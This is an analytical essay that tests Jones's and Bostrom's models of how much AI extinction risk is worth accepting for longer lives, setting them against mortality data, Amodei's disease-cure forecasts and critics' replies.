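The Gompertz law may also fail in extreme old age. After about age 80, recorded death rates rise more slowly than the law predicts, which Gompertz noticed, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (2019). Demographers disagree about whether death rates eventually stop rising.

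*Regularities in human mortality after age 105* (2021) found no rapid increase in death rates after that age in any of the populations it covered. *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus* (Newman, 2018) argues that plateaus in death rates at these ages come from bad records. Hardly anyone lives to 105, so a few younger people with the wrong age on file can make up a large share of those listed and pull the death rate down. Newman showed that errors in fewer than 1 in 10,000 records are enough to create a plateau, and that it disappears once the errors are corrected for. *Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders* (2024) treats the question as open, and notes that a plateau would mean human lifespan has no fixed maximum.

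The dispute hardly matters when death rates are halved. If the death rate in the example stopped rising at 105, life expectancy after the halving would be about a week longer than if the rate kept rising, because only 3% of people would live that long.

If each person's death rate stopped rising at 105, dividing all death rates by about 45 would be enough to double life expectancy, instead of 3,000. But Patricio's model includes another explanation for a plateau. Frail people die first, so the survivors at very old ages are unusually robust, and the average death rate levels off even though each individual's keeps rising. In that case, cutting death rates would keep more frail people alive, so the plateau would come later and the required cut would again be about 3,000-fold.

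### Jones's cutoff with rising death rates

Jones's formula works only with a constant death rate, so the simplest way to correct his halving is to find the constant rate that raises life expectancy by the same percentage as halving death rates in a real population. In the example, life expectancy rose by 8.7%, from 80 to 86.9 years. The same gain raises his 100 years to 108.7, which corresponds to a death rate of 0.92% instead of 0.5%.

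With γ = 2 and 10% growth, welfare with AI is 7/0.0192 − 1/0.1192 = 356.2. Welfare without AI is still 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/356.2, or 8.8%. Jones's cutoff for growth alone was 4.9%, so halving mortality adds about 4 percentage points to the acceptable risk, compared with 24 in his calculation. The cutoff changes little with other inputs. It is 9.3% with the American life table, and 9.4% with a starting life expectancy of 80 instead of 100.

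Jones could reply that the m in his formula is the death rate of a whole population. His 1% is close to the American crude death rate, which Goldstein and Lee put at about 9.1 per 1,000 before Covid. He could add that halving the death rate at every age halves m. That would be true at first, because half as many people would die in the year after AI halved everyone's chance of dying.

But the people who survive get older, and the death rate climbs back. Suppose the population in the example starts out stable, with the same number of births every year:

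| Years after death rates halve | Deaths per year, compared with before | Crude death rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100% | 12.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 73% | 8.7 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.3 |
| 30 | 95% | 11.0 |
| Long run | 100% | 11.5 |

In the long run, as many people die each year as before, because everyone who is born still dies. The population is larger, so the crude death rate ends up lower, but only by 8%.

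Jones's formula keeps m at its new value forever, so the long-run rate suits it much better than the temporary one. His own example with constant births and fixed lifespans also supports using the long-run rate, because the crude death rate in that example is one divided by life expectancy and halves only if people live twice as long.

The temporary drop still has some value, since people who would otherwise have died live longer. If the planner follows the crude death rate year by year, with constant births and a discount rate of 2% (which keeps welfare without AI at 325), the cutoff is about 11%.

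The acceptable risk is higher still for middle-aged people. A 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so seven extra years are a larger share of their remaining life than of a newborn's, and they come sooner. With a personal discount rate of 1% and Jones's values for everything else, a 40-year-old who cares only about their own life would accept a risk of about 18% for faster growth and halved death rates together, compared with 6% for growth alone. On a person-affecting view, 18% is a fairer estimate than 9%, because the average person alive today also has roughly 40 years left, using Bostrom's round figure.

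An AI that halved the rate of aging would bring the cutoff much closer to Jones's. Life expectancy in the example rises by 83%, from 80 to 146 years, and the equivalent constant death rate is 0.55%. That gives a cutoff of 26.8%, although the calculation assumes that everyone ages slowly from birth.

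## Nick Bostrom's assumption that everyone keeps the death rate of a 20-year-old

Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) develops rejuvenation medicine that gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live. Death rates would then stop rising with age, whereas halving the rate of aging would only slow the rise. In his model, life expectancy increases to about 1,400 years, and launching the superintelligence lengthens the average expected lifespan of people alive today as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%.

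### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom estimates that people have about 40 years left without superintelligence, which he gets by subtracting the median age of a little over 30 from a global life expectancy of roughly 73 and rounding. For life after superintelligence, he starts from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries. Between 0.05% and 0.08% of them die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If the death rate stayed at 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007).

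The simple cutoff, 1 − L₀/L₁, is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom also writes it in terms of the death rate before the launch, m₀, and the death rate after it, m₁. Launching raises life expectancy if the extinction risk x meets this condition:

x < 1 − m₁/m₀

His m₀ is 2.5% a year and his m₁ is 0.07%.

The 97% cutoff barely changes with other inputs. American men aged 20 had a death rate of 0.10% in 2024, which would give a life expectancy of 1,000 years and a cutoff of 96%. Age also makes little difference, since the cutoff is 96% for a 20-year-old American, who has about 60 years left, and 99% for an 80-year-old, who has nine.

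Bostrom assumes a much larger fall in mortality than Jones does. The death rate of Americans aged 85 and over would fall by a factor of about 180. In terms of the Gompertz law, the rate of aging falls to zero and everyone returns to the death rate they had at 20. People would still die, mainly in accidents, but half of them would live for more than 970 years.

Bostrom calls the assumption conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, or even copy minds into computers. But it is conservative only about what a superintelligence might eventually achieve, not about whether rejuvenation will work or how soon people will get it, both of which the model takes for granted.

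### Smaller gains and discounting

Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, from 40 to 60, which might happen if aging remained untreated and would give a cutoff of 33%. This is a large gain by the standards of demography, though he describes it as a very modest assumption. If death rates double about every seven years of age, medicine would have to cut them by about 86% at every age to give the average person 20 more years. Halving death rates would add about seven years and give a cutoff of 1 − 40/47, or 15%.

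All these figures give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom's later models discount future years, with 3% a year as the middle case, so a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. Each extra year also adds less value as a life gets longer, because Bostrom follows estimates from health economics and makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted length raised to the power of 0.74.

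Bostrom applies these adjustments to the timing of a launch, but his formulas also give a cutoff for choosing between launching now and never launching. The results below leave out any improvement in quality of life.

| Years left if the launch succeeds | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate and diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (death rates halved) | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 11% |
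| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% | 36% |

Discounting more than halves the 97% cutoff and makes the exact length of life after the launch almost irrelevant, since going from 1,400 years to immortality adds one percentage point. It also changes the comparison with Jones, whose 29% already includes discounting at 1%. At that rate, Bostrom's cutoff would be 69%.

The 44% cutoff is still too high for a typical person, because the model assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year from the start. A real 40-year-old will probably live through most of the next 40 years, so more of what they stand to lose is in the near future, where discounting reduces its value only slightly. With death rates that rise normally with age, the cutoff for a 40-year-old at a 3% discount rate is about 30%.

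Diminishing value has a weaker effect than people's caution might suggest. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Under his function, they should refuse that gamble but accept it if the chance of death were 40%.

### How long to wait

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch advanced AI, given that safety research might reduce the risk. Waiting is harmful because people keep dying at the current rate, and each of them misses 1,400 years of life.

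Suppose launching today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, which raises the chance of surviving a launch by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch today, so these deaths lower the average person's chance of survival by two percentage points. The two effects are nearly equal, and the best delay in Bostrom's model is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting a year removes five percentage points of risk, while deaths during the wait lower the average chance of survival by little more than one point, so a longer delay makes sense.

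The general rule is to launch once the risk falls below (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the remaining risk. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. Bostrom's recommended delays at that pace are:

| Risk if launched today | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and life is twice as good after launch | The same, with diminishing value |
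|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the advice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With no safety progress at all, it changes from launching immediately to never launching. (Readers who look up the undiscounted results should know about one misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, while its formula gives 31.4.)

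The recommended delays are short because the assumed health benefit is so large. If superintelligence added 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the recommended wait at a 20% risk would be 11 years instead of eight months. If it only halved death rates, the wait would be more than 18 years. The waits are longer in these cases because each person who died before superintelligence arrived would miss much less extra life.

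They also depend on an unrealistically high number of deaths. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. In his model, 2.5% die each year, more than three times as many. The 1/m shortcut causes this, because a constant death rate has to be 2.5% from the first year to give people 40 years on average, although most people alive today are decades from death.

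With the real death rate, a year's delay at a 20% risk still removes two percentage points of extinction risk, but deaths during that year offset only 0.6 of those points. The recommended wait becomes about 11 years, or closer to ten if the calculation accounts for today's population getting older. Both figures assume full rejuvenation and no discounting, as did the eight-month wait.

### If death rates fall before the launch

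The reason to hurry would weaken if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom examines this with a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system is available today. The remaining risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. He compares the best length of pause under different death rates:

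| Risk when the system becomes available | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Death rate falls to 0.07% | Death rate falls to 0.07%, discount rate 1.5% | Death rate doubles to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years | 3 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 7 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

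The discount rate is 3% except in the third column of results. The results here assume that superintelligence also makes life twice as good, which is why people who already have a life expectancy of 1,400 years would still accept some risk of extinction. If the only benefit of superintelligence were longer life, launching it would gain them nothing, and the acceptable risk in the model would be zero.

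An improvement in medicine can affect the decision before it arrives. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. If they waited 50 years, they would then face the current risk of death for five years and a tenth of it for 45 years, which is equivalent to waiting less than ten years at the current risk.

Bostrom argues that systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce mortality by much quickly, because many new treatments have to pass extensive clinical trials and then need more time to reach enough of the world's population. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be an increase, for example because of new biological weapons or a major war.

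After the launch, however, the death rate in his model immediately falls to 0.07%. Trials and manufacturing would presumably take time then too, unless the superintelligence could do without them. If rejuvenation arrived 20 years after the launch, the cutoff in his model would fall only from 97% to 95% without discounting, but from 44% to 21% with a 3% discount rate.

The constant death rate exaggerates this effect for the middle-aged and understates it for the old. It implies that 39% of people would die during the 20 years. If death rates rose with age, only about 6% of 40-year-olds would die in that time, and their cutoff would drop from 30% to 28%. Among 80-year-olds, fewer than 3% would live to receive the treatment. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, but this argument assumes the medicine comes in time for them.

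### Objections to the model

Several readers complained that Bostrom analyses safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that biotechnology will extend life without superintelligence. Replying to comments on his paper, Bostrom gave no probability but agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), would be a good reason to launch superintelligence later. He added that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

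If people alive today have a chance q of getting the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, the 97% cutoff falls to 97% × (1 − q). A 10% chance lowers it to 87%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 49%. The readers are therefore right that this probability belongs in the main calculation, although it would have to be large to bring the undiscounted cutoff down to a level most people would call cautious.

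A related complaint is that Bostrom assumes the health benefit without giving evidence for it. He has acknowledged that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when AI is quite dangerous. One reader pointed out that he could just as well have chosen a million years or a billion. Bostrom answered that even then his later models wouldn't recommend an immediate launch in every case. His table of cutoffs supports this, since unlimited life raises the discounted cutoff only to 45%.

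That reply deals with lifespans longer than 1,400 years, but the more serious doubt is whether rejuvenation will work at all. No existing treatment gives old people the death rate of the young. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a successful superintelligence delivers the full 1,400 years to people alive today, and that otherwise their death rates don't change. Without discounting, the cutoff is still 77%, because a tenth of 1,400 years is 140 years. With a 3% discount rate, it falls to 7%. So anyone who discounts the future needs good evidence for rejuvenation before accepting a large risk.

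Another objection is based on a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On this reading, the simple model would also approve of killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but a 97% chance of extinction is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the killing would leave about 250 million survivors.

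Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, so they have a reason to dislike a lottery with a few very long-lived winners.

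These are fair answers to the charge that he endorses mass killing, but the model still leaves out future generations, and its results are very sensitive to that choice. One reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay before launch increased from eight months to 11 years, and these people could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

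The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but largely ignores their preferences. He guesses that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He offers no survey to support this, and people may not give considered answers to such a strange question. Separately, Haggstrom argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

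Bostrom answered similar complaints from other readers by saying that a patient can benefit from an analysis of an operation and still make the final decision. He also said that he regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible moral outlook and wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. He writes in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

### The deaths from each year of delay

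Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, and others reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument that doesn't model lifespans. They argue that if advanced AI would bring cures for the diseases that kill people, each year of delay leads to 60 to 70 million deaths that AI would have prevented.

In one worked example, AI carries a 2% risk of extinction and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, or 680 million in total, 8.3% of everyone alive. The pause would lower each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Among people who already exist, it would therefore lead to about eight times as many deaths as it prevents. By this measure, a pause is worthwhile only if it reduces extinction risk by roughly 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts.

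The argument holds only if AI would prevent practically all of these deaths, and for so long that missing the cure is as bad as being killed in an AI catastrophe. The rejuvenation Bostrom assumes would meet this condition, but curing a single disease would not, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else.

If AI only halved death rates, half of the people who die in a given year would have died that year anyway. The other half would have lived about 14 more years in the example population, which has a life expectancy of 80, so the average loss is seven years per death. The ten-year pause would then lose about 4.8 billion years of life. Avoiding a 1% chance of extinction would save about 3.9 billion, if the average person had 47 years left. The pause would roughly break even, instead of losing eight times as many years of life as it saves.

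The argument can hold even if clinical trials are slow. If treatments take 20 years to reach patients, a one-year pause makes them arrive in year 21 instead of year 20, too late for the people who die in between. But this requires a pause in building superintelligence to delay medicine by the same amount, and it might not. If governments halted the most dangerous systems and let researchers keep using narrower AI to develop drugs, some of the treatments could still arrive on time.

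## Dario Amodei's forecast of doubled lifespans and an end to major diseases

Jones and Bostrom assume a health benefit to see what follows from it, whereas Dario Amodei argues that AI will bring one and predicts when. In 2024 he forecast that AI would double the human lifespan to about 150 years. In November 2026 he told investors that cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's and mental illness would be gone in less than a decade. The second forecast implies a much smaller gain in lifespan, because ending cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's would add about seven years to American life expectancy, a tenth of the increase needed to reach 150.

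### The argument of *Machines of Loving Grace*

Amodei assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for weeks at a time and runs as millions of copies. He calls this "powerful AI" and counts the years in his forecast from when it first exists. When he wrote the essay, he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Amodei expects advanced AI to do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, directing robots or human assistants to run them, and inventing new methods. He says people often mistake this for a tool that only analyses existing data.

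Amodei bases the tenfold speed-up on his view of how biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Some discoveries also came late. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

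This evidence is suggestive, but some of it relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks overdue because everyone now knows it worked, and nobody counts the equally promising ideas that would have wasted 25 years. Scientists who succeed once also get more money and better students, so repeated success doesn't reflect talent alone.

Amodei's other main premise is that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA Covid vaccines in nine months, and he thinks a drug that works very well could get through trials in about a year.

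Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to be done in sequence. He expects a few rare cancers and drug-resistant infections to remain, and he thinks the damage in people who already have Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse. He also warns that his list of predictions isn't based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

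Amodei's cancer forecast goes further than the trend he cites. He observes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and expects AI to make reductions of 95% or more possible. At 2% a year, the rate would fall by 64% after 50 years of progress and 87% after 100. A 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

Amodei's case for doubled lifespans is weaker still. He considers another doubling to be on trend because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But that was a gain of 35 years, and another 35 would bring life expectancy to 110. To reach 150, it would have to grow by the same proportion over the full century of progress. Half a century of progress at that rate would bring it to about 106.

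Amodei acknowledges that the last century's gains in lifespan came mostly from preventing early deaths and that slowing aging will require different treatments. In a footnote, he says he is willing to trust the trend anyway because smooth trends are often the sum of very different parts. He points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats and to turtles that live for 200 years. If people did reach 150, he suggests, further advances might come soon enough to let many of those alive today live as long as they liked, though he says biology may not allow it. He adds that if researchers doubled the human lifespan within five to ten years, they might not know it by then.

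### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, Amodei wrote on X that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years. Arianna Huffington quotes the post in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (2026), an opinion article for *Time*. The same month, he said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered on their promises, according to Constantin's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026). He also promised "some early glimmers in the coming months" from Anthropic's work in biology and medicine, according to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026).

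In a video that Anthropic released on November 10 to begin marketing its shares, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The essay was more cautious about three of the four, predicting better treatment for heart disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and cures for most mental illness.

*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a letter to investors from Anthropic's seven founders that is more guarded than the video. The founders believe AI will greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. They give no deadline and don't include mental illness in the list. They already claim some results, including cutting the time needed to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes.

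Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made a broader claim than Amodei. As Huffington recounts, he told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI could help cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so".

Hassabis has also said that AI could reduce a ten-year process to months or even weeks, but reporters disagree about which process he meant. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, applies the remark to developing a new drug, while Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, applies it to drug discovery. The difference is large because discovery ends before human trials begin. Hassabis acknowledged that researchers still have to show that a compound works and has no harmful side effects.

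| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, in his essay | Cancer deaths cut by 95% or more, Alzheimer's prevented, heart disease better treated, lifespan doubled | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI |
| 2025 | Hassabis, on television | All disease cured | Perhaps a decade or so |
| August 2026 | Amodei, on X | Most disease cured | About 5 to 10 years |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's founders, in their letter | Cures for several major diseases possible | None given |
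| November 2026 | Amodei, in the investor video | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness gone | Less than 10 years |

### Replies from doctors and drug companies

Most of the critics who answered the video objected to the deadline. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. The American cardiologist Eric Topol also called it impossible, though he described himself as very optimistic about what AI can do for health. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, collected Topol's post and many others in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026).

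Their argument is mostly about how long drug trials take. Amodei's decade ends in November 2036. One biotech researcher quoted by Marcus allows five to eight years for testing in patients, so the cures would have to enter trials between late 2028 and late 2031. An anonymous poster gives a longer median of ten years from first human test to approval, based on the 20 most recently approved drugs. At that pace, the cures would already have to be in human trials. Ramesh reports that Anthropic has six research partners in drug development and has started its own programmes, some of them for rare childhood diseases, but that most of this work hasn't reached human testing.

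Drug companies that use AI report faster development, but far less than a tenfold speedup. Chris Boerner, who runs Bristol Myers Squibb, told MedCity News that his company is on course to beat its target of developing drugs 30% faster, which would cut a ten-year process to seven years. He warned the industry against promising to cure cancer even "in our lifetime".

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had tested about 50 AI firms on a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. News reports have quoted his phrase "complete BS" alongside Amodei's forecast, but according to Ramesh, Leiden was responding to a claim that AI could cure 90% of diseases in seven years. His company also tested the tools those firms had at the time, whereas Amodei is forecasting what a much stronger AI would do.

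Other objections would apply even if the deadline were 2056. Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, wrote that the map of biology is "still largely a blank page". Vas Narasimhan of Novartis thinks the hardest problem is knowing whether a drug's target is the right one for the disease, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis each have a single molecular cause, while cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's don't. To understand those three, scientists need data on how bodies change over decades, which accumulate only as fast as people age.

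This is the main substantive disagreement. Amodei agrees that good data are scarce, but he expects AI to invent new ways to measure what happens inside the body. If an early sign reliably predicted who would develop Alzheimer's at 80, researchers could test a preventive drug on 60-year-olds without waiting 20 years. Without such a sign, millions of brilliant AI biologists wouldn't shorten the wait by much.

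Huffington also argues that behaviour such as diet, exercise and sleep accounts for an estimated 80% of chronic disease and premature death, and that AI cannot change human nature. But that doesn't rule out a medical solution, since the new weight-loss drugs that Amodei's essay mentions treat obesity, which depends heavily on behaviour.

Hardly any of these critics rule out cures. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, thinks medicine could realistically turn advanced cancer into a chronic condition, like HIV.

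Amodei moderated his claims on November 19, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that he repeated that powerful AI working with people could compress a century of progress into a decade, but also said that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials would still take time. The article doesn't present these remarks as a response to his critics.

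### What ending the main killers would add

Demographers can calculate how life expectancy would change if major diseases ended, as Amodei forecasts. They use **cause deletion**, which means removing one cause of death from the life table and recalculating the table.

People who are saved from cancer can still die of a stroke, pneumonia or a fall. Demographers call these other causes **competing risks**, and the standard method allows for them at each age:

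p′ = p^(1 − r)

Here p is the chance of surviving an age band today, r is the share of deaths in that band due to the deleted cause, and p′ is the chance of surviving the band without that cause.

In the 2024 American life table, 88,595 of every 100,000 people reach 60 and 58,997 reach 80, so the chance of surviving from 60 to 80 is 66.6%. If cancer causes a quarter of the 29,598 deaths in between, it kills about 7,400 people. Without cancer, the chance rises to 73.7%. About 6,300 of those 7,400 people reach 80, and the other 1,100 die of something else first. People who reach 80 live about nine more years on average.

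American death certificates attribute about 22% of deaths to heart disease, 20% to cancer and 4% to Alzheimer's. If those shares were the same at every age, deleting each cause would have roughly these effects:

| Cause removed | Life expectancy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | – |
| Alzheimer's | 79.5 | 0.5 years |
| Cancer | 81.6 | 2.6 years |
| Heart disease | 81.9 | 2.9 years |
| All three | 86.0 | 7.0 years |

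Removing all three adds a year more than the sum of the separate gains, because someone who survives cancer no longer risks dying of heart disease soon afterwards.

The real shares vary with age. Cancer causes a larger share of deaths among people in their sixties than in their nineties, so curing it would add slightly more than the table shows. Alzheimer's mostly kills the very old, so curing it would add less, although doctors often leave it off death certificates.

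Published estimates that use the actual pattern of deaths by age are similar. *In Search of Methuselah*, a 1990 article in *Science* by S. Jay Olshansky, Bruce Carnes and Christine Cassel, estimated that eliminating cancer would add a little over three years to American life expectancy. Eliminating cancer, diabetes and all diseases of the heart and blood vessels would add 15 or 16 years. Those diseases caused about 70% of American deaths at the time, compared with the 46% in the table.

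All these figures assume that people saved from one disease are as healthy as anyone else their age. That is probably too optimistic, since smoking, for example, causes both cancer and heart disease. A treatment that prevented several diseases at once could do better than the figures in the table.

Death certificates seldom list mental illness as the cause of death. Its largest direct effect on mortality is through suicide, which causes under 2% of American deaths but often kills people who had decades left to live. Preventing every suicide would add perhaps half a year to life expectancy. Curing depression or schizophrenia would bring enormous benefits, mostly to quality of life.

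### Why doubling lifespans requires slower aging

People cured of individual diseases can still die from other causes, and that risk keeps rising with age. In the earlier example population, raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 without slowing aging would require preventing 99.9% of deaths at every age, including most fatal accidents.

Hassabis's "all disease" could mean far more than Amodei's four diseases. If it covered every illness that becomes more common with age, few people would die except by accident or violence, and lifespans could approach those Bostrom assumes. Deaths from falls would still rise with age unless medicine also kept people's bones and balance from deteriorating.

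The other way to reach an average lifespan of 150 is to slow aging. Halving the rate of aging from birth would nearly be enough, but people who are already adults would need a stronger treatment. For 40-year-olds to live to 150 on average, their rate of aging would have to fall by three-quarters immediately.

The distinction between curing diseases and slowing aging also determines how much the deadline matters. For a 40-year-old in the example population, the gains and the simple risk cutoffs are:

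| Treatment arrives | Extra years if the three diseases end | Cutoff | Extra years if the rate of aging halves | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6.0 | 13% | 27.4 | 40% |
| In 10 years | 5.6 | 12% | 18.5 | 31% |
| In 30 years | 3.8 | 8% | 4.8 | 11% |

For a 40-year-old, cures lose little of their value if they take ten years to arrive, since few people die of these diseases in their forties, but slower aging loses a third of its value. If slower aging takes 30 years to arrive, it is worth hardly more than the cures, because the person is already 70.

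Delay lowers the cutoff less for Jones's planner, who also counts people not yet born. In his model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, corrected as before for death rates that rise with age, ending the three diseases immediately gives a cutoff of about 9%. A life expectancy of 150 gives a cutoff of 28% if it arrives immediately and 19% if it arrives after 30 years.

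## How fast death rates have fallen in the past

Since 1900, the age-standardised death rate in the United States has fallen by about 1% a year, which halves it every 69 years. Japan nearly halved its death rate within a decade of the Second World War, but it was recovering from wartime destruction and using medicines that other countries already had.

### From annual declines to halving times

If a death rate falls by the same percentage every year, the time it takes to halve is roughly:

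years to halve = 0.69/annual rate of decline

The number of years a death rate takes to halve is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by its annual rate of decline. A decline of 1% a year halves the death rate in about 69 years, and 2% a year in about 35. Halving it within ten years requires a decline of about 6.7% a year.

At the historical pace, the American death rate would halve in about a lifetime. Jones's model assumes the same drop happens on the day advanced AI is deployed. If Amodei is right that AI could speed up biology tenfold, and death rates fell ten times faster too, the halving would take about seven years.

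### The United States and Japan

*75 Years of Mortality in the United States, 1935–2010* (Hoyert 2012) divides the decline in US death rates into three periods. The table adds the years since 2010, using the 2025 rate from Ahmad and colleagues, and gives the annual rate of decline for each period.

| Period | Fall in the age-standardised death rate | Fall per year | Years to halve at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
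| 1935–1954 | 29% | 1.8% | 38 |
| 1955–1968 | 2% | 0.2% | about 450 |
| 1969–2010 | 41% | 1.3% | 54 |
| 2010–2025 | 8% | 0.5% | about 130 |

Hoyert links the first fall to antibiotics and other new drugs, the near-standstill after 1955 partly to diseases caused by smoking, and the fall in the third period to better prevention and treatment of heart disease and stroke. Over the full 90 years the rate fell 63%, from 1,860.1 to 689.2 per 100,000, which is less than one and a half halvings.

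The rate fell much faster in 2025, by 4.6%, which would halve it in 15 years if it continued. But the recent falls have mostly reversed the rise during the pandemic. As McPhillips reported for CNN, the rate has dropped 22% since 2021 but is only about 4% lower than in 2019, an average decline of about 0.6% a year. *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026), from the federal health agency CDC, gives a rate of 750.5 for 2023, slightly higher than in 2010.

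Death rates have fallen least among old people. According to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, an annual review of the American public pension system, the death rate for children under 15 fell by 2.83% a year between 1900 and 2024, while the rate for people aged 65 and over fell by 0.77% a year. Over those 124 years, that compounds to a 97% fall for children and a 62% fall for people aged 65 and over.

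Death rates have fallen faster in Japan than in the United States, especially in old age. According to Japanese health ministry figures, women's age-standardised death rate fell by two-thirds between 1970 and 2010, or 2.7% a year, fast enough to halve it every 25 years. *Biodemographic Trajectories of Longevity* (1998) found that from the early 1970s, death rates fell by about 3% a year among Japanese women in their eighties and 2% a year among those in their nineties.

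Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, report that a 65-year-old Japanese woman could expect 13 more years of life in 1950 and 22 around 2000. If death rates rise by about 10% with each year of age, as in the earlier example population, then death rates after 65 fell by roughly 70% in those 50 years, or 2.4% a year. Japanese women's life expectancy at birth has risen little recently, from 86.3 years in 2010 to 87.1 in 2024.

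### Why life expectancy nearly doubled

Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* puts life expectancy in 1900 at around 50 years in the most advantaged countries and around 25 in many poorer ones. US life expectancy has risen about 60% since then, from about 49 years to 79, so "nearly doubled" overstates the US increase.

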